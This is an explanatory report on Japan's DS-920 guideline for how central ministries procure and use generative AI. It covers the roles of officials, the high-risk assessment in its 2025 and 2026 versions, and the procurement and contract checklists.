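# Japan's government guideline on procuring and using generative AI (DS-920)

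## What the guideline is, whom it binds and what it covers

DS-920 is the set of rules that Japan's central ministries follow when they buy or use generative AI, which produces text, images, program code and similar material. Its full name is the guideline on procuring and using generative AI for the evolution and innovation of public administration. It belongs to the Digital Society Promotion Standard Guidelines, a government series on building and managing the state's information systems. The Digital Agency drafted it with the economy and communications ministries. According to the Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025), the Executive Board of the Council for the Promotion of a Digital Society, a government coordinating body, approved the first edition on 27 May 2025. The Digital Agency's *The Guideline for Japanese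 Government’s Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026) records that the board approved version 2.0 on 12 June 2026. The new version took effect on 1 September.

The Digital Agency is the national office responsible for the government's digital systems, and a 2021 law gives it oversight of how ministries build and run them. It also leads the promotion of generative AI within government. Its reason is that Japan's population is shrinking and ageing. In *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025), a report on how its staff of about 1,200 use the technology, it argues that national and local government cannot keep public services going without AI.

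By 2025 ministries were planning many kinds of uses for generative AI, and the Digital Agency was running hackathons and trials to find more. The main domestic guidance, the AI Guidelines for Business, was voluntary and written mostly for companies. A June 2024 cabinet plan had called for rules to act as guardrails, partly to encourage innovation. The Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), the first edition of DS-920, describes this background, along with the principles for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed under Japan's presidency in 2023 and the rules that other governments were writing for their own use of AI.

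### The 2023 agreement on ChatGPT

Ministries already had a common procedure for using ChatGPT and similar services at work, under an agreement they made in 2023. A ministry that wanted to use such a service reported its plan to the AI Strategy Team, a cross-ministry group, and sought its consent. The government wrote question-and-answer papers to help ministries apply the agreement. The October 2023 paper, *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024 copy on a lawyer's website), covers conditions such as telling people that a service uses generative AI, deciding who is responsible for reused output, assessing the risks of training data and prompts, and logging inputs and outputs. Much of this reappears in DS-920.

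DS-920 mainly changed who decides on uses of generative AI. A central team approved individual uses under the agreement, whereas each ministry now decides for itself through one of its senior officials, with advice from a central board. The Agency presents this as a further development of the agreement, which it merged into the guideline so that ministries would track AI use, manage its risks and promote it under one set of rules. According to a footnote in version 2.0, the agreement no longer applies.

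The 2025 version of DS-920 was also narrower than what it replaced, because it applied only to text generation. The June 2023 paper, also titled *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せに関するQ&A* (2024) in the lawyer's copy, lists the image generator Stable Diffusion and the translation service DeepL alongside ChatGPT as examples of generative AI. Image generators had therefore been subject to a common reporting procedure, but in 2025 the government instead recommended that each ministry manage their risks suitably. The guideline did not cover them until 2026.

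### Two consultations and two editions

The public had 15 days to comment on the first draft, from 28 March to 11 April 2025. In the notice opening the consultation, *Opinions will be invited on the (proposed) Guidelines for the Procurement*, the Digital Agency said it would not reply to comments individually and might publish them in summary. It announced the outcome in *Results of Public Comments on the draft for “The Guideline*.

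The guideline took effect in stages. Ministries were to start on the governance arrangements in fiscal 2025, including appointing the responsible senior official. The whole guideline applied to systems that a ministry procured or used from fiscal 2026, which began on 1 April 2026. It also covered planning and tender notices before that date for fiscal 2026 projects. For fiscal 2025 systems, ministries were to follow the guideline as far as they could.

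Work on revising the guideline began before it fully applied. When the guideline's expert Advisory Board first met on 18 September 2025, it already had a paper on possible improvements. In January 2026 the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定方針案* (2026), slides for the Board's second meeting, explained that a revision was needed because the technology and its uses were developing so fast that unforeseen risks might appear. The Board discussed a draft on 10 March, and the Digital Agency's *Opinions will be invited on the draft revision of the "Guidelines* invited comments in a second consultation from 18 March to 8 April.

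The minutes of the March meeting, the Digital Agency's *第3回 先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026), mark two draft companion papers as non-public, one on avoiding intellectual property infringement and one on the terms of use for AI services that ministries offer to citizens. The published slides, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026), include only an outline of each.

The secretariat revised the draft in light of public comments from the second consultation. On 30 April the Board considered the revised draft in writing, together with a list of the main changes since March. All members approved it and left minor corrections to the chair, Kadobayashi, according to the Digital Agency's *The 4th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026). The Agency announced the outcome of the consultation in *The results of the public comment period on the revised draft*.

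### What the rules are for

The Agency calls the guideline a guardrail for promoting generative AI, and it wants promotion and risk management to go together as two sides of one task. Both editions list the same nine benefits that it hopes for:

- more efficient and effective achievement of administrative purposes
- better policy planning
- better gathering and analysis of information
- higher quality in the government's policies, documents and analyses
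- more useful existing government systems
- better function, quality and value for money across all the generative AI that government uses
- a more competitive Japanese AI industry
- safer AI that works across borders
- stronger data governance in government

The guideline's aims openly include industrial policy. Version 2.0, the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), also links those aims to the national AI guidelines of December 2025, under which the state should lead in using AI, raise public understanding of it, work on its governance and account for its own use.

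The Agency lists risks that matter more to a government than to most companies. A model may produce text that is not politically neutral. It may handle Japanese history or culture so badly that an official statement harms the national interest. A ministry may be unable to trace the grounds for a decision, and so unable to explain it to citizens. Relying on one supplier or one family of models may raise costs and entrench a bias.

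When the two aims conflict, the guideline favours use. Ministries should introduce low-risk internal applications quickly. Riskier projects that promise real improvement should also go ahead where possible, with suitable safeguards and support. Neither edition forbids a use merely because it is high-risk. A ministry decides whether a use is high-risk with the help of a short questionnaire, and must report high-risk uses to the Advisory Board.

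### Binding, but without a penalty

Both editions are labelled "Normative", the term used in the government's series for documents that ministries must follow when they build and manage information systems. DS-920 is thus an internal administrative rule of the executive and does not have the force of a statute. Neither edition sets a penalty for ministries or officials who ignore it.

Supervision puts pressure on ministries to comply. As part of its statutory oversight of government IT, the Digital Agency checks ministries' planned AI systems and how they handle risk, and it reports what it learns to the Advisory Board. The Board can also ask for a report on any project, including one that the ministry has judged low-risk. The effect of this supervision depends on how willing the Agency is to press other ministries. Many provisions also give officials discretion. Officials are to balance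 the burden of each measure against the risk, and may drop, relax or extend particular requirements to suit the project.

DS-920 is addressed directly to officials in the central ministries and agencies. The government also "expects" practice in line with the guideline from independent administrative agencies, which are public bodies at arm's length from the ministries, and from certain corporations designated under the cybersecurity law. It hopes that local governments will consult the guideline where useful. Suppliers have no direct duties under DS-920. Officials have to secure a supplier's compliance through the tender, the contract and later supervision, so a requirement that the planner leaves out of the specification and the contract will usually not bind the supplier.

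The guideline excludes some systems entirely, and the exclusions are the same in both editions. It excludes systems that handle specially designated secrets under the 2013 secrecy law, important economic security information under a 2024 law, or documents that need to be handled as secret under the rules on administrative records. It also excludes systems with information that is, or could become, sensitive on matters such as national security or public safety and order. The guideline provides no test for whether information "could become" sensitive, which is much harder to settle than whether a document is a designated secret, something an official can look up. On a broad reading, much police and defence work would be exempt from both the procurement rules and the reporting duties.

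### The officials and bodies involved

DS-920 divides the work among five roles. Several of them involve "risk cases", which are failures particular to generative AI, or signs of such failures, that could have serious effects. A discriminatory output is one example.

| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer (CAIO) | An official at the level of the ministry's chief digital officer or deputy | Promotes AI use, writes the ministry's rules for staff and its procedure for risk cases, arranges training, makes the final decision on risk level, reports to the Advisory Board |
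| Planner | Officials in the units that plan and buy a system | Sets the purpose, analyses the risks, prepares the specification and contract, tests the system before release |
| Developer | Officials who build a system in-house | Follows the section for developers in the AI Guidelines for Business |
| Provider | Officials who run a system for colleagues or the public | Watches for poor quality, bias, misuse and leaks, and responds to risk cases |
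| User | Officials who use a system in their work | Follows the ministry's rules and those of the particular system |

The developer's role is smaller in practice than it looks, because ministries mostly hire companies to build their systems and the planner writes the requirements for developers into the specification. The guideline also reaches users indirectly, through the rules that the CAIO and the planner write. When the Digital Agency runs a shared system for several ministries, there may be planners and providers in more than one place, and they have to agree on who is responsible for what.

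The CAIO is the central figure, responsible both for promoting AI across the ministry and for deciding whether a given use is risky enough to report. The guideline combines these duties because it treats promotion and risk management as one task, and the advantage is that someone senior knows about every system. But the duties can conflict, and no one inside the ministry has the separate job of objecting. As a partial check, the CAIO consults the ministry's chief information security officer when information security affects the risk level.

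The Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board (the Advisory Board) provides a further check from outside the ministry. Its members are experts in AI, risk management and cybersecurity, and may include officials as well as outsiders. The Digital Agency provides the secretariat, and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that works on evaluating AI, takes part. CAIOs send the Board an overview of their ministry's systems about once a quarter. They also report projects that are likely to be high-risk, as well as risk cases. The Board assesses these projects and suggests ways to reduce the risk, but it cannot veto them. It also collects good practice, advises on preventing repeat failures and reviews the guideline itself. It met five times between September 2025 and July 2026, once in writing. The Digital Agency's *The 5th Advanced AI Utilization Advisory Board* (2026) shows that it had returned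 to routine business by the July meeting, with the ministries' periodic reports first on the agenda.

Officials can take everyday questions to the AI consultation desk, also at the Digital Agency. They can ask what a provision means, how to apply the technology to a task, whether a borderline case counts as high-risk, and what to look out for in a purchase. The Agency also runs a liaison meeting of all the CAIOs, where it passes on the Board's discussions and, since the revision, warnings about particular AI systems.

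The Digital Agency drafts the rules, promotes the technology, answers questions and staffs the Board, and it has built its own generative AI service, Gennai. Having one organisation in all these roles probably makes advice quick and consistent, but it also means the Board's independence depends heavily on its outside members.

### From text to voice, images and agents

In 2025 the guideline covered text generation by systems built on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. If a system produced both text and images, the rules applied to the text. The Agency promised only to consider extending the guideline later to image and video generators and AI agents.

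Under Version 2.0, the full rules now apply in principle to generative AI that takes text or voice as input and produces text, images or voice, such as speech transcription tools and illustration generators. The Agency added related risks to its list: an official may publish a picture without noticing that it resembles someone's copyrighted work, and a voice service may happen to sound like a well-known person.

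Only the guideline's governance and incident rules apply to a second group of systems, which take images or video as input, generate video, or carry out more advanced tasks, as AI agents do. Following the AI Guidelines for Business, the Agency defines an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts autonomously towards a particular goal, and "autonomously" includes fairly modest degrees of autonomy. The CAIO has to keep track of the systems in this group, report likely high-risk ones to the Board and respond to risk cases, but the guideline contains no specific requirements for buying or running them. The one exception is for systems on which staff can build their own agents, where a few rules cover agents that act without anyone checking the output.

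The Agency attributes the lighter treatment to the current state of AI use in government. This treatment leaves the systems that can do the most without human intervention with the fewest concrete rules. Oddly, a tool that draws a picture also gets the full rules, while one that reads a scanned form or a photograph may get only the governance rules. Many chat systems accept both text and pictures, but version 2.0 has no equivalent of the 2025 sentence on mixed systems. A careful planner would therefore probably apply the full rules to the text side and ask the consultation desk about the rest.

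The supplementary provisions of version 2.0 set three dates. CAIOs had until 30 June 2026, 18 days after adoption, to settle the measures that the new text requires of them, such as updated rules for staff. That was tight even for a ministry that only had to amend its existing rules. The governance rules for agents, video and the rest of that group applied from 1 July, and everything else from 1 September. The provisions contain no separate rule for purchases already under way on that day, so a planner in the middle of a tender that summer had to work out which edition to use.

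## Deciding whether a use is high-risk

Once a ministry knows that DS-920 covers a planned system, it has to decide whether the use is likely to be high-risk. The planner and the CAIO assess this together at the planning stage.

The decision starts with the high-risk assessment sheet in Annex 1. An official enters the name of the system and the responsible unit, answers a few multiple-choice questions and can add comments. The sheet then shows whether the use is "likely" or "unlikely" to be high-risk. These results appear below as high and low.

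### The four questions of 2025

The first version of the sheet had four questions. The Digital Agency published the full wording in its April 2025 draft of the guideline.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who uses the system? | The public or others outside the ministries; officials in several ministries; officials in one ministry; undecided |
| What work is it for? | Work in which negligence could have serious effects; other work; undecided |
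| What happens to confidential or personal data? | The system stores it or learns from it; the system handles it without storing or learning from it; the system does not handle it; undecided |
| Does anyone judge the output? | Staff use it without judging whether it is appropriate; staff judge it first; undecided |

A note in the guideline lists kinds of work that could have serious effects. They include work that greatly affects people's basic rights or safety, work in sensitive policy fields, and work that affects life, health or property. They also include work that requires a professional qualification and work that the government must be able to explain in detail.

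The data question concerns "confidentiality level 2", the grade below secret documents. Personal information belongs to this grade because it is exempt from disclosure, according to the communications ministry's slides, *自治体におけるＡＩの利用に関するワーキンググループ（第４回）事務局提出資料* (2025). The question therefore mattered for much ordinary office work, since letters, applications and staff records all contain personal information.

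A fixed flow chart turned the answers into a rating. The guideline's own examples and the slides that the Digital Agency prepared for the Board in January 2026 show how it treated the main situations:

- If the system stored confidential or personal data or learned from it, the rating was high, even for a system inside one ministry with proper access controls.
- If people outside the ministries used the system, the rating was high, even if the only users were municipal staff or particular companies.
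- If the work could have serious effects, the rating was high for a system offered to outsiders and for one that used personal data.
- If the work could not have serious effects and the users all belonged to one ministry, the rating was low even when nobody judged the output. This assumes that the system did not store sensitive data or learn from it.
- If several ministries shared such a system, the rating was low when officials judged the output. Sharing could otherwise lead to a stricter result than use in a single ministry.

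An "undecided" answer had the same effect as the riskiest answer to that question. This gave planners a reason to settle the design early, but it also caused some false alarms. The revised flow chart that the Digital Agency showed the Board in March 2026 has no "undecided" answers, so a planner who does not yet know has to assume an answer.

### What a high rating leads to

The sheet contains only a proposed rating, and the CAIO makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version, the CAIO had to base that decision on the sheet. Version 2.0 weakened this requirement, and the CAIO now has to "also refer to" the sheet, according to the Digital Agency's comparison of the two texts. Version 2.0 also adds that the CAIO decides in light of any consultation with the AI consultation desk or the Board. It warns against applying the criteria mechanically. The CAIO should consider how people will actually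 use the system, for example whether they can easily open the sources behind an answer.

If the CAIO decides that a use is likely to be high-risk, the report to the Board must cover the project's content and purpose, measures to reduce risk, and plans for maintaining quality, including after launch. The Board can advise on the project but not veto it. The reporting provisions don't set a waiting period or require the ministry to follow the advice. The Digital Agency's slides for the Board's first meeting present the advice and the consultation desk as ways to help riskier projects go ahead safely and effectively.

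A high rating is thus more a referral to experts than a restriction. It still puts some pressure on the ministry, which has to write down its safeguards and show them to people outside the ministry. A ministry that ignored the Board's advice and then had a serious failure would also find its decision hard to defend.

After planning, the duty to report still applies during construction, at release and in operation if a change of circumstances makes a use potentially high-risk. It also applies when a ministry discovers only later that a system contains generative AI, for example because a supplier added an AI feature to existing software. Some uses that rated low in 2025 now rate high under the revision. The Digital Agency's text of version 2.0 refers to changes of circumstances "and the like", which is broad enough to include a change in the test, so a careful CAIO would rate older systems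 again.

### Why the Agency rewrote the test

The Agency concluded that the sheet's risk ratings were too high for some well-protected uses, and that extending the guideline to images and agents would make the ratings for other uses too low.

The biggest change was removing the data question. The Agency expected many more projects to involve level 2 or personal data, and argued that proper protection within a ministry keeps the risk of leaks down. In January it relied mainly on the government's general cybersecurity rules, which require every system to restrict access according to how sensitive the information is. It thought a generative AI system with such controls was not much more likely to leak than any other system. By March it had added the condition that safeguards specific to generative AI would be mandatory wherever a system might take in confidential information or learn from it.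 These safeguards appear in the rules for planners, providers and users, and in the procurement checklist.

The Agency's argument is reasonable for an assistant that only records its conversations. It is weaker for a system that learns from personal data, because the model might later reveal that data to someone with no right to see it. The new safeguards address this danger, but the ministry has to put them in place itself. The old question would have brought the project to the Board's attention, and none of the remaining questions concerns leaks.

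The Aichi prefectural government (愛知県) set a different threshold in its adaptation of the 2025 sheet. Its staff answer whether the system handles information of "importance A" or above, with no separate option for data that the system neither stores nor learns from. The adaptation also keeps the 2025 wording on "negligence", which the Agency has since found unclear. Local governments that copied the sheet have to decide for themselves whether to follow the revision.

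Officials could not tell whose "negligence" the question referred to or what it consisted of. Version 2.0 refers instead to defects in what the AI generates, such as wrong information. The Agency also noticed that the note on serious effects covered people's lives, health and property but not companies, so it added to the note work that could seriously affect a company's business.

The Agency made two changes to how it rates risk by who uses the system. It now gives the same rating to use in one ministry and use across several, because all officials are subject to rules on AI and receive training. It also treats outsiders like officials if they know enough about generative AI or about the work to judge the output. Municipal staff are a clear example, as the old sheet grouped them with the general public.

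The 2025 text treated shared systems more strictly because a failure would affect more people, and the first of these changes does not address that risk. Training does not alter the number of people affected. A fault in a service like Gennai, which staff across the ministries use, could cause errors in many offices at once, but the number of ministries using a system no longer affects whether a use is judged high-risk.

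The last change made the test stricter. Using AI for minor work within one ministry used to rate low even if nobody reviewed the output, but now rates high in that case. The Agency explained that once the assessment covered image generators and agents, it could not say in general how much harm unreviewed output might do.

The resulting flow is much simpler. A use is rated high-risk if defects in the output could have serious effects or if the general public uses the system. Any other use is rated low-risk if someone judges the output and high-risk if no one does.

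### Five uses under both versions

The table applies both versions to five uses. Except in the last row, the work is routine and errors would not have serious effects.

| Use | 2025 version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant for one ministry's staff that stores level 2 data, with officials judging the output | High | Low |
| Automatic email replies from one ministry that nobody checks, with no storage of or learning from sensitive data | Low | High |
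| A search service that guides registered citizens to government procedures | High | Low |
| A drafting tool for municipal staff who can judge the output | High | Low |
| A tool whose errors could affect an official procedure and force a company to suspend business | Unclear | High |

The assistant is the kind of project the Agency wanted to stop sending to the Board. It may summarise internal papers or draft replies, and an official reads the result before using it. Most of the risk comes from who can see the stored data, which is a familiar problem in government IT. The low rating seems right as long as the ministry applies the new safeguards.

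Version 2.0 includes the email case as an example and bases its rating on the danger of sending a false answer. The 2025 rating wrongly depended on whether the system stored incoming emails, which usually contain names and addresses. A system that stored them would have been rated high and the same system without storage low, although the danger of a false answer was the same.

However, requiring an official to approve each reply is enough to change the rating to low. The criteria do not define how carefully the official must read, and someone who approves hundreds of drafts a day may soon stop noticing mistakes. The example also treats the system as used within one ministry, although the people who rely on the replies may be outside it.

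The company case was unclear in 2025 because the note did not mention companies, though an official could have counted a suspended business as harm to property. Under version 2.0, the use gets a high rating on the first question, and review does not change that rating on the sheet.

### Can registered citizens judge the output?

The search service is also an example from version 2.0, and its low-risk classification is the hardest to justify. People register on a website, and a generative AI service searches for government services that match their needs and summarises them. The site then directs them to the page for the right procedure. The guideline classifies this use as low-risk because it treats the work as having no serious effects and the users as "specified outsiders" who judge the output.

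Version 2.0 limits specified outsiders to people who can use their own knowledge of the risks of generative AI, or of the work concerned, to judge whether the output is appropriate. It mentions local governments and private companies. A municipal welfare officer fits this description well, because the officer knows the rules that the system summarises. A citizen with an account may know nothing about the risks or the rules, even if registration has confirmed their identity. Many people will use such a service because they do not know which benefits or procedures apply to them.

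The design of the service is a better justification for the low rating. It leads the user to a specific procedure page, where they can read the conditions before applying, so a wrong suggestion may waste only a few minutes. This fits the guideline's advice to consider whether sources are easy to open. But if the search leaves out an allowance the user could have claimed, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. The same justification would also apply to an open website without registration, which the flow would rate high because it serves the general public.

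The final question does not correct the mistake. In 2025 it concerned judgement by government officials, but version 2.0 refers to "officials and others". The example doesn't describe an official reading the search results, so the citizen must judge them. The answers to two of the three questions therefore depend on the assumption that registered citizens can judge the output. If they can't, they belong with the general public and the service should be rated high-risk.

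The example also assumes that errors would not have serious effects. That is plausible for a search about library cards or parking permits. If the service covers disability benefits or emergency loans, however, a missed entry could cost someone money they need to live on. A planner could then reasonably answer the first question differently.

A CAIO who follows the example complies with the guideline, but planners should be cautious about applying the example to similar services. If they cannot explain why their particular users can judge the output, they should treat those users as the general public and report the project. Reporting has little downside because it does not stop the project.

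### Ministries rating their own projects

The ministry that wants a system also rates its risk, and there are good reasons for this. An official without technical training can complete the sheet quickly, and the ministry usually knows better than a central body how much harm an error in a particular document would do. Requiring central approval for each use, as the 2023 agreement did, would delay the many minor uses that the government wants to introduce quickly, and the Board, which meets every few months, could not examine them all.

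The objection is that the planner has an interest in a low rating and also supplies the answers, while the CAIO who confirms the rating is also responsible for promoting AI. The questions give both of them a lot of discretion, since "serious" effects and "judging" the output are matters of degree. The revision made this worse. It dropped the question about whether a system stores personal data, which a third party can check. The question about users used to be fairly factual too, but for outside users the answer now depends on an opinion about their abilities.

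Officials probably have little reason to understate a system's risk deliberately, because a high rating leads only to a report and some advice. They seem more likely to understate it out of optimism. They rate a system while planning it, often before anyone has measured its error rate, and they may expect to check every answer. A year later, if the tool has usually been right and the workload has grown, they may be checking only as a formality. The ministry is supposed to reassess the use at that point, but someone has to notice and admit that the practice has changed.

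Outside checks, such as the Board's power to request a report on any project, will catch a risk rating that is too low only if someone looks at projects the ministry has described as safe. The Board could use this power to examine a small sample of these projects each quarter, which would also show how often ministries rate their own systems too low.

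## Writing the specification and the contract

Once the ministry has settled the risk level, the planner can prepare the specification and the contract, which make the guideline's requirements binding on the supplier.

Planners should first check whether a shared government service would meet the need. Under a 2025 law, ministries that build a system must consider using the Government Cloud, the state's common cloud platform. The Digital Agency expects that AI services on such platforms could be better value, more secure and easier to connect to other systems.

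### Three ways of buying

DS-920 distinguishes three main ways of obtaining a system:

- **A:** The ministry accepts the supplier's standard terms and uses the service as it is.
- **B:** The ministry uses an existing service under standard terms, but also signs an individual contract.
- **C:** The ministry commissions its own system under an individual contract.

Option A in principle excludes confidential information, which includes personal information, so much ordinary office work needs B or C. The reason seems to be the risk the Agency describes in the contract checklist, that a supplier may be free to use whatever the ministry enters unless a contract limits this. A ministry that just clicks "agree" on a public chat service cannot negotiate how the company stores its data or whether it trains a model on them. The template for ministries' staff rules allows exceptions to the exclusion,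 with permission from the official responsible for information security.

Option A requires approval even when no confidential information is involved. The planner submits an application stating the purpose and the range of users, and an authorised official decides. The planner also compares the standard terms with the procurement and contract checklists. If the terms lack something the ministry requires, the planner should consider option B or C.

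Under B and C, planners can adjust the requirements to the project's scale, its risk and the kind of work involved. Applying all of them to a small trial may be excessive, while a high-risk use may need extra ones.

### Cloud services and servers abroad

If a cloud service will handle confidential information, the planner must in principle choose it from the registers of ISMAP, the government's security assessment scheme for cloud services. The checks in DS-920 still apply to registered services because they cover risks specific to generative AI, such as false or biased answers.

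Cloud companies often offer models from several developers on one platform, and the 2025 version did not explain how ISMAP applied to such platforms. Version 2.0 adds a clarification from the ISMAP website. If the company has registered its AI platform and the platform's security controls cover the data that the models handle, the service normally counts as meeting ISMAP's security requirements. The individual models don't have to be registered. A planner should ask whether the registration covers the AI platform, since a company may have registered only its other services.

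This makes it easier for ministries to adopt new models, because a cloud company can add one without registering it separately. However, the clarification covers only data security, and a new model on a registered platform may still give worse answers than the old one.

A separate notice deals with the risk of servers abroad. The secretariat of the Executive Board, which later approved DS-920, issued it in February 2025 to address the use of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, and similar services at work. Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, reports that the notice covered the law that applies to the data and did not assess the technology or the company's conduct. Hamamoto works for TIMEWELL, which sells AI products to businesses.

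DS-920 builds on this notice. Officials must consider that foreign law applies to servers abroad and that a foreign government might censor or seize data there. They must also seek advice from the government's cybersecurity office before deciding, even if the service is free. The provision refers to generative AI in general and lists no exempt services, so planners may be unsure when a routine service needs this consultation. The provision does not forbid using servers abroad.

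### The procurement checklist

The planner writes the specification from the procurement checklist in Annex 3. The checklist contains only requirements specific to generative AI, so the planner also needs the government's ordinary templates for IT purchases.

Baseline items should in principle appear in every purchase. Conditional items become baseline in certain circumstances, for example when the public uses the system. The remaining items are optional and can earn a bidder extra points. A count of the two checklists gives these totals:

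| Group | Subjects | 2025 version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's organisation | AI governance, staff training, incident procedures, knowledge of current rules and technology | 5 baseline | 5 baseline |
| Development and operation | Data handling, quality, model updates, supplier lock-in, Japanese language and culture, environment | 4 baseline, 5 extra-point | 5 baseline, 5 extra-point |
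| System functions | Harmful and false output, fairness, misuse, personal data, intellectual property, security, explanations, stability, data quality, records | 10 baseline, 4 conditional, 1 extra-point | 10 baseline, 7 conditional, 1 extra-point |
| Total | | 29 (19 baseline) | 33 (20 baseline) |

For most requirements, a reference sheet suggests measures that would meet them and evidence that the supplier could provide. Three entries from the 2025 edition, which the Digital Agency published with its annexes, show how this works:

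| Requirement | Example measure | Example evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can declare that it follows the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business | Complete the checklist that accompanies those guidelines and be able to explain the answers | The completed checklist |
| The supplier reduces the risks of a major model update | Test the quality and safety of the new model before switching | A document explaining how such testing is possible |
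| The supplier takes steps to prevent false information | Put the same factual questions to different models and compare the answers | The test results |

The planner puts the requirement into the specification. The measures are only examples, so a supplier can meet the requirement in another way. Version 2.0 makes clear that bidders should propose the measures and the planner should evaluate them.

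The suggested evidence varies in strength. Test results show how a system performed, but many entries call only for a document describing a method. For example, a supplier can explain how its system refuses dangerous requests without showing how often it does so. Planners who need to know how often should ask for test results in the tender or measure this in their own tests before release.

The comparison between models also has limits, because two models may make the same mistake. The 2025 measure called for answers that agreed and were correct. In version 2.0, this test checks only whether the answers agree, and other measures, such as comparing retrieved documents with known correct answers, deal with accuracy.

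Version 2.0 also softened several requirements. In 2025 a public system's output had to be free of harmful bias and unjust discrimination, but now the supplier only has to limit such output. The new wording is more realistic, since no supplier can guarantee that a language model will never produce a biased sentence. It also weakens the ministry's claim when one appears, because the supplier can reply that it had a filter.

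### Two purchases

Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot that answers the public's questions and handles personal data. Under the 2025 version the planner started with the 19 baseline items and added all four conditional ones:

- People can tell that the answers come from an AI system.
- The system does not unfairly steer their decisions.
- The output is free of harmful bias and unjust discrimination.
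- The system protects personal data, privacy and intellectual property.

That made 23 items. Under version 2.0, the same chatbot starts at 24 because the baseline has one more item. The total rises to 27 if the system also handles other people's intellectual property, the project involves training a model, and the service has to be highly reliable.

In the guideline's example, an internal tool for searching large numbers of documents may not need the requirements on harmful output and false information. Omitting both would reduce the baseline from 19 items to 17 in the 2025 version, and from 20 to 18 in version 2.0. If the tool handles personal information, the planner has to add one item back.

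A planner can reasonably drop the requirement on false information if the tool only lists documents, but should keep it for any tool that writes answers. Many AI search tools also summarise what they find, and an official may rely on a summary without opening the source. The example measures under the requirement include checking whether an answer matches the documents retrieved, which is the check a summarising tool needs most.

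### Supplier lock-in, intellectual property and recovery

A ministry is locked in when changing supplier costs so much that it stays with a poor or expensive service. In 2025 the only baseline item on lock-in was that the supplier be able to state which model and version it used. With that information a ministry knows what it depends on, but the information does little to help it change supplier.

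Version 2.0 adds a baseline item requiring suppliers to design and run systems to allow for a later change of supplier or system. Its examples include standard interfaces and a software layer between the model and the rest of the system. If the ministry replaces the model, the supplier can change that layer and leave most of the system unchanged.

Hamamoto notes that the ability to choose among several models remains an extra-point item, and approves of this order of priorities because models change quickly and a badly designed system can last for years. One gap in the revision is that exporting past chats and saved prompts (the instructions staff give the system) also earns only extra points, so a ministry could have a system that is easy to move and still lose the material its staff built up in it. Planners can avoid this by making export compulsory.

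The revision also separates intellectual property from personal data. The 2025 checklist combined them in one conditional item, and all its example measures concerned personal data or privacy. Version 2.0 has one item on personal data and two on intellectual property:

- **When the system generates material:** The supplier protects copyright and other intellectual property, as well as people's rights over their image and voice. One example measure is a filter.
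- **When the project trains a model:** The supplier checks that it may use the training data. The data may come with a licence, or the use may fall under an exception in copyright law. The supplier should also respect technical blocks that website owners place on data collection.

Another new item requires suppliers of systems that need high reliability to be able to contain a failure quickly and restore the service. They might switch to another model, remove malicious training data or keep a separate control channel that still works when the main system fails. The 2025 checklist required procedures for responding to incidents but did not specifically require recovery.

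The Agency also greatly expanded the security examples. Under one of them, a system that consults or learns from confidential information someone enters should not use that information in answers to people without permission to see it. This example is particularly important because the high-risk assessment no longer includes a question about confidential data. A footnote in the rules for planners describes such leaks as a risk they need to address, but the checklist includes the safeguard only as an example under a broader baseline item. A planner who copies only the baseline item will leave the safeguard out of the specification, so it is safer to include its full wording.

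Version 2.0 also requires the planner to obtain information about the model, the system's design and its main performance measures. For training data and methods, the planner only has to make a reasonable effort to get the information needed for the risk analysis.

### What the contract should settle

The contract checklist in Annex 4 of the 2025 version has eight items. The planner can put them in the contract or the specification.

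| Item | What the parties settle | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | How the supplier may use prompts and raw training data, and who holds the rights | The supplier using ministry data for its own purposes |
| Processed inputs | The same questions for training sets and other material made from the inputs | The supplier reusing the data in another form |
| Outputs | What the supplier must deliver or guarantee, who holds the rights, and who else may receive the output | The ministry being unable to share or publish results |
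| Processed outputs | Rights in material that users edit, and conditions for passing it on | Disputes over documents that officials have reworked |
| Completion | When the system is finished and how the ministry accepts it | Payment for an unfinished system |
| Know-how | How each side may use the other's methods and experience | The supplier using the ministry's knowledge elsewhere without agreement |
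| Incidents | Duties to limit damage, find the cause, provide data and accept audits | A supplier withholding the records needed to explain a failure |
| Loss of expected quality | Duties to limit damage, find the cause and make improvements | A system that becomes worse after acceptance |

The items on processed material are easy to overlook. If a supplier turns a ministry's old enquiries into a training set, a clause that covers only the original enquiries may leave the supplier free to use the training set for another customer. Version 2.0 adds a similar point about document search systems. The ministry usually receives the searchable database, but the contract should also specify whether it gets the programs that prepared the documents. Without them, a new supplier may have to repeat the work.

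The incident item covers more of the supplier's internal information than any other item. The data that a supplier provides after a failure may include training data and algorithms, within reasonable limits. A supplier that builds its service on another developer's model may not have that information, so the planner should find out before signing what the supplier can provide.

The Agency largely rewrote the item on completion in version 2.0. According to the new note, a supplier often cannot promise a set level of accuracy, because performance depends partly on the underlying model and its training data. In that case, the ministry should pay for technical support to improve quality rather than demand a guaranteed result. It can still require the supplier to deliver identifiable parts, such as the user interface, databases and filters.

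This avoids promises that suppliers cannot keep, but it increases the ministry's risk of paying for a system whose answers are too poor to use. To limit this risk, the contract could include agreed test questions and state how much further work the supplier must do if the results are bad. According to Hamamoto, the revised checklist has nine items, all baseline.

### Small suppliers

Government rules from January 2024 require planners to give digital startups credit in evaluations. The Agency also encourages planners to buy online software through its Digital Marketplace, where ministries can buy quickly and smaller companies can reach them more easily. The 2025 version also described a research grant scheme whose recipients can enter almost any government tender regardless of their bidding grade or past deliveries, but Version 2.0 leaves that description out.

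The checklist partly works against these preferences. All five requirements on the supplier's organisation are baseline, and the suggested evidence includes governance rules, training records and incident plans. A large IT company probably has most of these documents already. A company with ten staff may have to write them for its first tender, and may know little about the training data of a model it gets from someone else. A startup can get extra credit in scoring but must still meet the baseline requirements.

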